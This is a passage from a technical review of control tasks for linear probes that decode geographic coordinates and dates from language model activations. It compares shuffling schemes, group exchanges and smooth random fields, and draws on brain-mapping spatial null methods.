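The simplest way to make random targets is to draw latitude-longitude pairs with replacement from the real coordinates. In a large dataset, about 37% of the real locations go unused and others occur more than once. With a few hundred entities, the mean and spread of the control targets can differ noticeably from those of the real ones, whereas a permutation preserves both exactly. Independent draws are convenient when the dataset may grow, because a new entity can receive a target without changing the others.

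A researcher can also draw points uniformly from the globe. Longitude is then uniform between −180° and 180°, but latitude must be the arcsine of a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Drawing latitude uniformly would put a third of all points within 30° of a pole, where only 13% of the Earth's surface lies. Even a correct uniform draw puts most targets in the sea and loses the clustering of real places. Gaussian values can match the real coordinates' mean, spread, and correlation between latitude and longitude, but some latitudes may fall outside the range of −90° to 90°.

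None of these choices changes the expected training R² of a linear probe with a fixed λ, because the fit explains the same average share of variance whenever the targets are drawn independently of the activations from one distribution, whatever its shape. The choices do affect errors in kilometres. If the targets are uniform over the globe, any constant prediction is wrong by an average of a quarter of the Earth's circumference, or about 10,000 kilometres. Real places are more clustered, so a constant prediction located among them has a smaller average error. A uniform control therefore has a larger baseline error, which makes the real probe look better by comparison for a reason unrelated to the activations.

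Dates are often heavily skewed. Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of historical figures allows at most 350 people per decade. Filling every decade would take about 105,000 people, but the dataset has 37,539, so many decades must have far fewer than 350. In a simpler, invented dataset, 90% of the dates might be spread evenly from 1800 to 2000 and 10% over the first millennium BC. The mean would be about 1660 and the standard deviation about 730 years. Random targets drawn from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation would place nearly a third of the people after 2000. Permuting the real dates or sampling from them keeps every target within the real range.

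Even after permutation, the skew in the dates can make the control score vary more from one shuffle to the next. In the invented dataset, the ancient tenth accounts for about 90% of the variance, so when some entities have much higher leverage than others, the score depends on which entities receive those few dates.

Permuting coordinates among entities preserves their distribution over entities, but it can change their distribution over the activations the probe trains on if some entities have more activations than others. For example, if London has 500 activations and a village has one, a permutation can assign the village's coordinates to 500 activations. Wang and colleagues draw each item's random value from the distribution over tokens, in which common items count more. This preserves the distribution of values over activations on average, although a single draw can deviate if a few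 items supply most of the data. Using the same number of prompts for every entity removes the problem.

### Which entities share a target

The unit of randomisation is the set of activations that must share one random value. An entity with several names should be a single unit. "Bombay" and "Mumbai" have the same true coordinates, so giving them separate control targets would make the control task harder to learn than the real one. This would lower the control score and inflate the gap between the real and control scores.

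Different places with the same name cause the opposite problem. In identical prompts, "Paris" in France and "Paris" in Texas produce identical activations, so a probe must predict the same location for both. The best remedy is to remove such names or make them distinct in both tasks. Any remaining duplicates should share a control target, because Hewitt and Liang's structure requirement makes the target a function of the input. Sharing a target makes the control slightly easier than the real task, where the true locations conflict, so it tends to understate the excess.

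It is harder to decide whether near-identical entities, such as the buildings of one university, should share a random target. Their true coordinates are very similar, and their names and activations may be too. Four fifths of the New York dataset is about 15,870 locations, so if each location had its own random target, an unpenalised probe with 4,096 weights would fit an expected 26% of the variance. Suppose instead that these locations form 8,000 complexes, with almost the same activation throughout each complex. With one random target per complex, the probe has only 8,000 values to fit, and the expected share rises to about 51%. The same probe then appears to have twice the capacity to memorise. Shared targets are the better match for a real task in which neighbours have nearly the same coordinates.

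Units that share a target should also stay on the same side of the split when the test is meant to use unseen entities. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with complexes and works by the same artist. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026), which includes probes for continuous properties of molecules, groups the molecules by scaffold (their rings and the links between them, without side chains).

A random control won't reliably reveal a breach of this rule. With 31,668 world places in training, the formulas of the previous section give control scores of 0.13 on training entities and −0.15 on unseen ones. If a tenth of the test items were aliases of training entities with the same activation and target, the overall score would rise only to about −0.12, because a linear probe trained on so many entities memorises little of their targets.

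Random targets can also be assigned to units coarser than the entity. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and tied the control label to the last token before the verb. For places, one could similarly draw one random location for each final token, so that all names ending in "Lake" have the same target. Unseen names share final tokens with names in training, so a probe could succeed at this control even on held-out entities. Subtracting the control score from the real score would show how much better the probe predicts true coordinates than arbitrary values attached to the last token.

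Probes can score higher on such a control than on the real task. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this happened at every checkpoint for two grammatical properties, the length of a dependency and its depth in the sentence. They explain that a linear probe can easily read word identity from the activations, while the real labels depend more on context. A coordinate probe could therefore score below a last-token control even if the activations contain geographic information.

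*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) randomizes labels in two ways on the same data. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer, which happens more often for early positions in the chain. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe's excess over it measures what the probe decodes beyond position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so an excess over it means that the probe can separate successes from failures within a position. All 50 probes exceeded this second control, by a mean of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

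### Shuffling before or after the split

When the same entities appear in both the training and test sets, in different contexts, the researcher must assign each entity's target once, before splitting the data. Separate assignments would give Lyon one target in training and another in the test, so memorising the first would not help the probe predict the second.

When the training and test sets share no entities and the split is random, shuffling before or after the split makes little difference. Shuffling within the training set leaves the mean and spread of its targets unchanged, so any standardisation stays the same. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, permuted molecular properties within the training set only and left the activations unchanged. The R² on test molecules fell to about zero or slightly below. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*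 (2026), the control probe likewise trains on shuffled values and is scored against the true values in the test episodes. Scoring against shuffled test values would give the same result on average, since the training shuffle has already removed any systematic relation between predictions and true values.

Whether the coordinates are shuffled before or after the train-test split matters when the test set is a whole region or period. Suppose Africa is held out, the training places have a mean latitude of 35°, and the African places have a mean of 5° and a standard deviation of 18°. A probe that always predicts the training mean has an R² of about −2.8 on the real task. Shuffling all places before the split spreads African coordinates over both sets, so the same strategy scores about 0. A real probe with an R² of −1 would then seem worse than the control, even though it predicts African latitudes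 much better than the training mean does. Shuffling separately within the training set and within Africa makes the comparison fair because it keeps the latitude distribution of each set unchanged.

Some researchers describe the control as shuffling the inputs instead of the targets. The two are equivalent when whole rows are shuffled. If *P* is the matrix that reorders the rows, fitting *Y* to *PA* gives exactly the same weights as fitting $P^TY$ to *A*. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, predicted one component of an answer word's activation from the same component of the question word's and a separator's activations. They shuffled the answers, but describe this as predicting answers from incorrect inputs. Across six models and six tasks, shuffling reduced R² from between 0.65 and 0.99 to 0.01 or 0.02.

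Each reported figure is the mean of the three best scores among all layers and 30 components. A single fit with two predictors and 1,000 random examples would have an expected training R² of only about 0.002, so selecting the best scores probably accounts for most of the rest. The comparison is still fair because the selection was the same for the real and the shuffled answers.

Shuffling each column of the activation matrix separately breaks the correlations between the numbers in an activation, which changes the singular values and therefore the effective degrees of freedom. The resulting score describes a probe trained on artificial data. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* departs further from the usual construction by giving its control probe the true physical state as input instead of a model's activations. All the models in the comparison share that control, so it provides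 a common scale for their errors, but it cannot measure how well a probe could fit random values from any one model's activations.

### Random targets for n-gram statistics

Wang and colleagues apply selectivity to continuous targets in a recent study of when language models acquire different kinds of information. They use 19 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Their five continuous targets are statistics of n-grams (short runs of tokens) computed from the WikiText-103 corpus. Three are the log probabilities of a token by itself (unigram), given the one before it (bigram), and given the two before it (trigram). The other two are the pointwise mutual information (PMI) for pairs and triples of tokens, which here measures how much the first token changes the log probability of the last.

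At the final checkpoint, the best layer for each target had these scores on held-out data:

| Target | R², Pythia-410M | R², Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram log probability | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| Bigram log probability | 0.835 | 0.824 |
| Bigram PMI | 0.644 | 0.625 |
| Trigram log probability | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| Trigram PMI | 0.157 | 0.179 |

Each distinct bigram has a single control value. The 1,035 held-out bigrams are a fifth of the total, so the probe trains on only about 4,140 random values, spread over 16,685 training tokens. Wang and colleagues draw the values separately for training and test. This has no effect here, because the two sets share no n-gram and the control could not have detected memorisation anyway. But separate draws would invalidate a control that tests familiar entities in new contexts.

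An appendix compares selectivity with the raw scores. For all five statistics, the control R² was negative throughout training, so selectivity was always higher than the real probe's score. It exceeded 1 for some of these tasks, which requires a control R² below −0.11 at a layer where the real R² is 0.89. For many of the twelve properties, the control scores hardly changed during training, so the selectivity curve was almost the raw curve shifted up or down.

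This barely weakens the paper's main argument, which depends on when a probe's score rises fastest, not how high it gets. Wang and colleagues compare that moment with an early peak in a measure of how strongly the training loss responds to the probe's directions. Using the raw score instead of selectivity changed which came first for only one of the twelve properties in each model. The choice of score would matter far more for a claim about how much a model encodes.

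The PMI targets separate components that the random control does not. A bigram log probability is the sum of the unigram log probability and the bigram PMI, so a probe can score well on it partly by estimating how common the token is. The gap between log probability and PMI is largest for trigrams, where R² is about 0.76 for the log probability and below 0.2 for the PMI. Drawing a random value for each triple removes all these components at once, so beating that control doesn't show which of them the probe predicts. Coordinates can be split similarly, into a country's location and a place's position within it.

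Wang and colleagues also describe a training failure that would affect dates badly. They trained their probes by gradient descent with the Adam optimiser, which moves the intercept by roughly 0.001 per step. Over a training run the intercept could move by between 0.66 and 4.25, depending on the task, which was too little to reach the mean unigram log probability of −6.93. When they centred the activations but not the targets, the held-out R² for three of the statistics fell to between −1.19 and −2.99, although the correlation between predicted and true values barely changed. With a mean year of 1700, the intercept would need about 1.7 million steps to reach the mean. Subtracting the training mean from both the real and the control targets solves this, and a ridge regression that computes its intercept exactly does not have the problem.

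### Whether the language model helps to learn random labels

Hewitt and Liang wrote that control tasks "by construction can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, dispute the inference from the control score to the probe. They tested a method without a separate probe on GPT-2. They placed 200 trainable vectors in front of the text, called a prefix, and adjusted them until the model itself produced the right part-of-speech tag for a given word. They compared this with a two-layer neural network and a linear classifier, on real tags and on tags drawn at random for each distinct word. They then repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with randomly reset weights (all figures are percentages or differences between percentages):

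| Language model | Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 | Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 | Linear classifier | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Reset GPT-2 | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Reset GPT-2 | Neural network | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Reset GPT-2 | Linear classifier | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

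Prompting was the least selective of the three methods on the pretrained model, which suggests that it learned the most by itself. But on the reset model it barely beat always guessing the most common tag, which gets 12.58% of real tags right, so there it seemed to learn the least. Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by rejecting the control's assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. If that were true, the probe's accuracy on random tags should not depend on the model it reads, yet all three methods did much worse on the reset model. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix acts like a set of small modules inside the network, which can redirect a pretrained model's abilities to a new task, even an arbitrary one.

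This explanation does not apply to a ridge regression on saved activations. The language model computes the activations before the random coordinates exist, and training the probe does not change the model, so the model cannot adapt to the control task as it can when a prefix steers it.

A weaker form of the objection does apply. The linear classifier's accuracy on random tags also fell, from 48.75% with the pretrained model to 35.76% with the reset model, even though training the classifier could not change the activations either. Li and colleagues trained every method for one pass through the data, so slower learning on the reset model's activations may explain part of the drop. But a pretrained model may also separate words more clearly, which makes arbitrary labels easier to learn. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend partly on their materials.

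For ridge regression, how much the model affects the control score depends on the type of control. On training entities, the formula for an unpenalised probe gives the same expected score for any two models whose activations have the same dimension. With a penalty, the score also depends on the spectrum of the activations. At a fixed λ, it depends even on their scale, because doubling every activation has the same effect on the predictions as dividing λ by four.

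When the test uses familiar entities in new contexts, the control score can depend heavily on how stable the model's activations for each name are across contexts. By the rough formula in the previous section, a probe with 4,096 features and 3,000 entities has a control R² of 0.73 if the ratio of between-context variance to between-entity variance is 0.1, but only 0.18 if the ratio is 0.3.

A control score from one model or layer can't be used for another, so each model and layer needs a control on its own activations. A language model that represents names more consistently than another may have a higher control score and lower selectivity, even if the two encode geography equally well.

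## Shuffling coordinates and dates while keeping regions or periods intact

Shuffling all the coordinates removes each place's position within its country, but it also scatters each country's places across the globe. A probe can therefore beat this control by a wide margin using only each place's country.

Gurnee and Tegmark described this possibility. They expect a language model to have a feature for each country that is on only for places in that country, with nearly perpendicular directions for different countries. A probe can multiply each feature by the coordinates of its country's centre and add up the products, which predicts that centre for every place in the country. The language model would then represent only country membership, and the probe would have learned the countries' positions from its training coordinates.

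They acknowledge that their tests, which left whole countries and centuries out of training, did not fully rule this out. The model might have a hierarchy of membership features that don't follow the borders of countries or decades, such as features for Siberia or the Mediterranean coast.

Barenholtz measured how well a probe with perfect country features could do. He predicted each test place's coordinates as the mean of the training places in its true country, which gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting the mean year of death for each person's true century gave an R² that rounds to 1.00, because 99.6% of the variance in year of death lies between centuries. Country or century alone could therefore produce higher scores than any published for these two datasets.

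Replications on newer models do not settle whether probes use coordinates or only country features. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) finds a linear world map in five model families with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, against a null score of about 0. It argues that the map is robust because decoding involves no intervention on the model and no selection of single neurons. But a probe that used only country features would also score far above 0. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, a linear probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct predicts three-dimensional positions with an average error of 535 miles. The analysis first excludes about 7,000 of 40,000 places because the model named the wrong country for them, which leaves the places where a probe based on country features would work best.

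Three controls can separate country or century membership from finer or larger structure:

| Control | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group shuffle | Each country's location and extent | Each place's position within its country |
| Group exchange | Each country's membership and internal layout | The arrangement of countries on the globe |
| Smooth random field | The similarity of neighbouring places | The relation of the targets to latitude and longitude |

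With each of these controls, a probe can learn something about unseen places if the training set contains other places from the same country or region. The probe's held-out score can therefore be well above 0, unlike with a full permutation.

### Shuffling within countries or centuries

A within-group shuffle follows the same steps as a full permutation, but separately for each country or period. Lyon may receive the coordinates of Marseille or Brest but not those of Lima. A historical figure who died in 1610 may receive the year 1685 but not 1450. The mean and spread of each group stay the same.

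*ParaGeo* (2026), a study of paralinguistic variation (differences in how something is said, apart from the words), applies the same design to categories. It shuffles 80 labels within each sentence, so neither the sentence nor its mix of labels can explain a result. Accuracy was 9.49% with the true labels and averaged 1.25% over 1,000 shuffles, which is the chance rate for 80 labels. The excess must come from a relation between features and labels that holds across sentences.

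On average, one entity in each group keeps its own coordinates, however large the group is. With 273 countries, as in Barenholtz's test set, fewer than 1% of the 39,585 world places would keep theirs. A country with only one place can't be shuffled, and in a country with two, both places keep their true coordinates half the time. If a dataset has many tiny groups, the researcher should leave them out of the comparison or merge them with their neighbours.

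The size of the groups determines what the control can test. A shuffle within Russia can move a place by thousands of kilometres, while a shuffle within Luxembourg moves a place by a few dozen. A probe that uses only features for Siberia and European Russia would therefore score higher on real coordinates than on coordinates shuffled within countries. Repeating the shuffle within states, provinces or grid squares tests for this, although smaller groups leave less variation to explain. For the other datasets, natural groups are the units that Gurnee and Tegmark left out of training: states for the United States, boroughs for New York, decades for songs, films and books, and single years for headlines.

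### Exchanging whole countries or centuries

A group exchange moves the countries and keeps the places within each country in their original arrangement:

1. Calculate the mean coordinates of each country and each place's offset from that mean.
2. Put the country means in a random order and assign them to the countries.
3. Add each place's original offset to the new mean of its country.

If the shuffle moves France to Peru's position, Lyon is still southeast of Paris, but both cities are now in South America. A shuffle of dates might move the seventeenth century to the fourth century BC while keeping its people in the same order.

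Adding offsets in degrees can distort a country's shape. A degree of longitude at 60° north covers half the distance it does at the equator, and if Canada moves to Norway's position, some of its northern islands end up beyond 90° north. A linear probe can fit such values easily, but errors in kilometres are no longer meaningful. To preserve distances within each country, the researcher can instead rotate it rigidly across the globe to its new centre.

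Countries also differ in their number of places. When a country with thousands of places swaps coordinates with a small one, the mean and variance of the whole dataset change. The R² for each swap should use the variance of that swap's own targets, which stays more stable when countries swap with others that have a similar number of places. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) uses a similar restriction on quarterly records of firms' actions. One of its controls gives each firm the entire history of another firm, and a stricter version swaps histories only between firms in the same decile by total number of actions.

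In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ridge regression to predict the locations of 284 European solar farms from three models' embeddings of satellite images. To test the predictions, they randomly reassigned the centres of geographical blocks while preserving the offsets within each block. They repeated this 999 times, refitting the regression and choosing its penalty again for each shuffle. The errors were smaller with the real coordinates than with any of the shuffled ones, which gives a p-value of 0.001, the smallest possible with 999 shuffles. No comparable test on a language model's activations seems to have been published.

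To test the country-membership explanation, Zhang and colleagues' design would need to split the places at random within countries and apply the same exchange to the training and test sets. They kept nearby farms on the same side of each split, so the probe had to predict locations in areas without training farms. After an exchange, the training data contain no information about the new positions of those areas, so every probe fails. A probe with country features can succeed on exchanged coordinates only if each country has places in both sets.

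### A worked example with four countries

Suppose four countries have equal numbers of places, with mean longitudes of −100, 0, 50 and 100 degrees and a standard deviation of 10 degrees within each country. The variance between countries is 5,468.75 and the variance within them is 100, so country means account for 5,468.75/5,568.75, or 98.2%, of the total variance in longitude.

Now compare two sets of activations. One contains a one-hot code, meaning four features of which exactly one is 1 and the others are 0, to mark the country. The other contains a single feature that equals the exact longitude. With many places and a linear probe, the expected R² values are these:

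| Target | One-hot country features | Exact longitude feature |
|---|---|---|
| Real longitudes | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Within-country shuffle | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Country exchange | 0.98 | about 0.33 on average |
| Full permutation | about 0 | about 0 |

Both probes beat the full permutation by almost the maximum amount, even though the country features don't encode where the countries are. A probe on these features has one free weight per country, so it can place the four countries anywhere, and neither partial shuffle lowers its score.

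After the within-country shuffle, the exact feature has a correlation of 0.982 with the targets, which squares to 0.96. The loss of 0.04 is about twice the within-country share of the variance. Half of the loss occurs because the shuffled offsets are unpredictable, and half because the feature still varies within countries in a way that no longer matches the targets.

The exchange result follows from a standard property of permutations. If *K* values are paired with a random reordering of themselves, the correlation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/(*K* − 1), so its square averages 1/(*K* − 1). For four equal countries, that average is 0.33, which variation within countries lowers to 0.32. For 200 countries, it is 0.005.

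With only four countries, R² varies greatly from one exchange to another. Swapping the countries at 50 and 100 degrees leaves an R² of 0.79 for the exact feature. Reversing the order of all four gives 0.82, because a linear probe can fit the reversed order with a negative weight. Four countries have only 24 possible arrangements, including the real one, so an exchange test can't produce a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.04. Real datasets with many countries or centuries avoid both problems.

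### Comparing scores at several capacities

The exchange separates the two probes in the example only because one of them has a single feature. Suppose the activations contain both the exact longitude and the country features. A probe can then subtract a country's old mean from the longitude, add its new mean and reproduce every exchanged map perfectly. Its excess over the exchange would be 0 even though the activations contain an exact map.

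Suppose a probe has *k* features selected without using the coordinates, and places in the same country have similar values on those features. If *K* countries swap positions on the map, they act like *K* training items with random targets, so an unpenalised probe reproduces on average about *k*/(*K* − 1) of the variance between countries. With 200 countries, that is 0.015 for 3 features, 0.25 for 50, and 1 for 199 or more. For the 29 centuries in Barenholtz's test set, 28 features are enough to reproduce all the variance between centuries. A probe with 4,096 features can therefore fit any arrangement of countries or centuries that the activations keep apart.

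The comparison should therefore cover a range of capacities, from a few features to all of them, with the same restriction on the real and exchanged targets. Capacity can be limited by using fewer principal components, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with the true coordinates, or by increasing λ. Suppose a probe with 10 features scores 0.80 on the real map and 0.05 on exchanged ones, while a probe with all the features scores 0.90 on both. The 10-feature scores would show that the activations arrange the countries in roughly their real layout along a few directions. With only the full probe's scores, we could not distinguish this layout from separate features for every country.

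Even without a feature for latitude or longitude, a few features for continents could let a low-capacity probe score much higher on the real map than on most exchanged maps, because they place France near Germany and far from Peru. Exchanging countries only within their own continent removes this advantage. If the low-capacity probe still scores higher on the real map, the activations also reflect where countries lie within each continent.

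### Rotations and shifts that change nothing

Some transformations make the targets look very different without making them any harder for a linear probe to predict. For example, adding 500 years to every date raises the probe's intercept by 500 but leaves its weights and errors unchanged. Reversing the timeline or converting years to days changes only the sign or size of the weights.

These are affine transformations, which multiply the targets by a fixed matrix and add a constant. Let the new targets be $Y' = YB + c$, where *B* is the matrix and *c* is added to every row. On centred data, the ridge weights become

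$$\hat{W}' = (A^TA+\lambda I)^{-1}A^TYB = \hat{W}B$$

If the probe uses the same λ for all axes and an unpenalized intercept, its predictions undergo the same transformation as the targets. Rotating the whole globe is one such transformation for three-dimensional coordinates like those in *There is a globe in your LLM*. Rotations preserve lengths, so every error in kilometres stays the same, as does an R² computed from the total error and total variance across all three axes. An equally weighted average of the R² for each axis may shift slightly because the rotation redistributes variance among the axes. This control doesn't test what the activations contain, because its score is the real score in another coordinate system.

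*MEL* (2026) measured a similar effect on the input side, with ridge regressions that predict brain scans from electrical recordings of the brain. Reordering the input features the same way for every example changed a score of about 0.507 by less than 0.000005. Shuffling the features separately for each example lowered it to as little as 0.156, and shuffled training labels gave 0.009. ParaGeo similarly warns that applying one permutation of category labels to all sentences would only rename the classes, so the study draws a new permutation for each sentence.

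Rotating the globe changes the score of a probe that predicts latitude and longitude in degrees, because these are not linear functions of three-dimensional position, but the change can be small. If places covered the globe evenly, a linear function of the three coordinates would predict latitude relative to any new pole with an R² of 0.99. A probe that can recover three-dimensional position from the activations would therefore predict latitude almost as well after the rotation. The score for longitude changes more, mainly because some places cross the line where longitude jumps from 180° to −180°, and this change reflects how we number the meridians.

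A circular shift of dates has the same weakness. It adds a constant to every date and moves those that pass the end of the range back to the beginning. If the dates are spread evenly and the shift is a fraction *f* of the range, the correlation between old and new dates is 1 − 6*f*(1 − *f*). A feature that encodes the original date exactly then predicts the shifted dates with an R² of 0.51 after a shift of 5% and 0.25 after a shift of half the range. The average over all possible shifts is 0.20, compared with about 0 for a full permutation.

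*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* shows that short shifts can preserve much of a real effect. Its observed score was 0.658, where 0.5 is chance. Shifting all the actions by one quarter gave scores between 0.627 and 0.675, and only a shift of four quarters lowered the score to 0.517. The paper therefore excludes short shifts from its control, because including them raises the control's average and makes the real effect look smaller.

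### Smooth random fields

A within-country shuffle and an exchange both depend on borders. A smooth random field is a control without borders. It assigns a random value to every point on the globe in such a way that nearby points have similar values. This similarity is called spatial autocorrelation. One way to describe it is the variogram, which is half the average squared difference between the values of two places as a function of the distance *h* between them:

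$$\gamma(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}E\left[(y_i-y_j)^2\right]$$

For a smooth field, the variogram is close to 0 at short distances and rises as places get further apart. A field has matched autocorrelation if its variogram follows that of the real targets. Moran's I summarises autocorrelation in one number. To compute it, we standardise the values, multiply them together for each pair of places, and average the products, giving more weight to close pairs. Moran's I is about 0 for values without spatial structure and positive when nearby places have similar values.

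Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, generated smooth fields by adding up 1,000 random waves. For a place at three-dimensional position *x*, the method gives

$$u(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N}}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(Z_{1j}\cos(k_j\cdot x) + Z_{2j}\sin(k_j\cdot x)\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of waves, the *Z* values are standard normal draws and each $k_j$ is a random vector that sets the direction and wavelength of one wave. If the components of $k_j$ are normal with standard deviation √2/ℓ, the variogram is approximately $\sigma^2(1-e^{-(h/\ell)^2})$, so the researcher controls the smoothness by choosing the distance ℓ. This method is practical for large datasets because the researcher doesn't have to compute the distances between all pairs of places. The world dataset has almost 800 million such pairs.

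Two independent fields can replace latitude and longitude. For dates, the same formula with a single time coordinate gives contemporaries similar values. A probe that uses only regional features can predict either geographic field well, because places in one region have nearly the same value. But a probe with a single exact longitude feature can't predict the field well unless it happens to rise or fall steadily from west to east.

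### Spatial nulls in brain mapping

Researchers who compare maps of the human brain have studied such controls in detail, because neighbouring parts of the brain also have similar values. Two smooth maps often correlate by chance, because a few large regions with high or low values can line up, and all the points in those regions then match. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* that a smooth map contains less information than the same number of independent values, so chance correlations are larger.

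An ordinary permutation ignores this. *Null map performance*, part of NiSpace's software documentation, reports a July 2026 benchmark with pairs of artificial brain maps that were unrelated by design. At realistic levels of smoothness, a test that permuted the regions independently found significant correlations in 60 to 70% of the pairs, at a threshold that should allow 5%. The maps behaved as though they had about 10 independent values, whether they were divided into 70 regions or 400. Full permutation of coordinates has a similar defect. If activations vary smoothly over the globe for any reason, a flexible probe will fit almost any smooth target better than a scrambled one.

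Three methods randomize a brain map while aiming to keep its smoothness. A spin test projects the map onto a sphere, rotates it at random and gives each point the value that lands nearest to it. To make a variogram-matched surrogate, the program BrainSMASH smooths and rescales a shuffled map until its variogram resembles that of the original. *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* adds a final step that replaces the surrogate's values with the original values in the same rank order, which preserves the original distribution. Eigenstrapping, introduced by Koussis and colleagues, splits a map into wave patterns of different wavelengths and randomly rotates those of similar wavelength among themselves.

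Koussis and colleagues tested all three on 1,000 pairs of unrelated maps at each of seven levels of smoothness. The rates of false positives at a 5% threshold were as follows for two of the levels, the first of which is at the upper end of the range that NiSpace considers typical of real brain data:

| Method | Smooth maps (α = 2) | Very smooth maps (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenstrapping | 5.0% | 5.2% |
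| Spin test | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| BrainSMASH | 29.2% | 36.3% |

The choice of method can change whether a correlation is statistically significant. For a correlation between a map of gene expression and a map of cognitive functions, BrainSMASH gave a p-value of 0.008, the spin test 0.062 and eigenstrapping 0.39. Koussis and colleagues suggest that BrainSMASH surrogates are too rough over long distances, which makes chance correlations look rarer than they are.

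Bazinet and colleagues traced the spin test's excess errors to the folds of the brain. The error rate was 5% at every level of smoothness for maps generated on a true sphere, but it rose with smoothness for maps generated on the folded surface, because flattening the folds onto a sphere changes the distances between points. In their simulations, discarding roughly the worst 77.5% of rotations restored the 5% rate, at the risk of missing real correlations. The Earth is already nearly a sphere, so this distortion would not affect places. Oceans would still be a problem, because a rotation moves many land locations into areas with no places.

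*Towards Causal Inference for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2020) gives a geographic example from a study of armed conflict and forest loss in Colombia. Moving the forest data in blocks of 100 by 100 kilometres, instead of using the original permutation, widened the range of chance results. The p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.008, which is weaker evidence but still significant.

### Why coordinates need a rougher field

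These methods need care when the mapped values are coordinates. If a spin test gives each place the coordinates of the place that lands on it, the new targets are almost exactly a rotation of the old ones, so a linear probe for three-dimensional position can fit them about as well. Spin tests work in brain mapping because mapped values such as gene expression are not linear functions of position. They would work equally well for a probe that predicts rainfall or population density.

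Eigenstrapping has the same problem. On a sphere, its coarsest wave patterns are the three coordinate axes, and rotating them among themselves produces another set of axes.

A perfectly matched variogram is no better, because a field that matches the smoothness of the coordinates exactly is another version of the coordinates. For places spread evenly over a globe of radius 1, the variogram of one coordinate is $h^2/6$, where *h* is the straight-line distance through the globe. The only Gaussian random field on the sphere that has this variogram, and has the same statistics in all places and directions, is a constant plus a random linear combination of the three coordinates. The random-wave formula approaches the same limit as ℓ grows, since a very long wave looks like a straight slope across the whole globe.

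The researcher has to match the variogram over short distances, say up to the width of a large country, and let the field vary more than the coordinates do over longer distances. A linear regression of each random field on the true three-dimensional coordinates shows whether the field differs enough from them. If the R² is 0.80, the field is mostly a linear combination of the true coordinates, so a high control score is expected. If the R² is 0.05, the comparison is informative, but the control is also rougher than the real target, and part of the real probe's advantage may arise because smoother targets are easier to predict. Scores for several values of ℓ, from a few hundred to a few thousand kilometres, show how much the advantage depends on this choice.

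The brain-mapping results also give reason to be cautious about p-values from these fields. NiSpace reports that all the methods in its benchmark produce too many false positives for very smooth maps, and coordinates are about as smooth as a map can be. Its documentation also advises against spatial nulls for data without autocorrelation, where they again produce too many false positives. The within-group shuffle and the group exchange don't require a model of smoothness, so they are easier to defend as controls for coordinates and dates.

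### Measuring position within a country or century

When the score is R², a within-group shuffle can miss a modest but real ability to order places within a country, because the drop in R² can be too small to show after rounding. Differences within countries account for only 4% of the variance in latitude and 3% in longitude. Even an exact latitude feature would lose only about 0.08 in R² under a within-country shuffle, since the shuffled latitudes would still have a correlation of about 0.96 with the true ones, and 0.96² is 0.92. For year of death shuffled within centuries, the loss would be less than 0.01.

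Barenholtz therefore measured this ability separately. He subtracted each country's mean from the test targets and from the predictions, then correlated the remaining offsets. A probe that puts every place at the centre of its country scores 0 on this within-group correlation. The probe on Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and the one on Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller model, scored 0.20 and 0.12.

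R² can even rise when predictions lose the information within regions or periods that the shuffle should detect. Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2-7B prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country. This discarded all information about position within countries, but R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude. For year of death, using the average prediction for each person's true century raised R² from 0.78 to 0.94.

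The cause is that the predicted offsets are too large. If their correlation with the true offsets is *r*, they reduce the squared error only when their standard deviation is less than 2*r* times that of the true offsets. For latitude, *r* is 0.35, so the limit is 0.7 times. The change in R² from 0.88 to 0.93 implies that the predicted offsets were about 1.5 times as spread out as the true ones. The probe put places within a country in a partly correct order but spread them much too widely.

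The activations contain more information about position within countries than this probe extracted. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from a one-hot code of each place's country, and trained a new probe on what remained. Its R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected without country information, but its within-country correlation rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. This is probably because differences between countries account for about 24 times as much of the variance in latitude as differences within them, so training set the original probe's weights mainly to separate countries. The directions it used for this also varied among places in the same country, which disturbed their predicted order.

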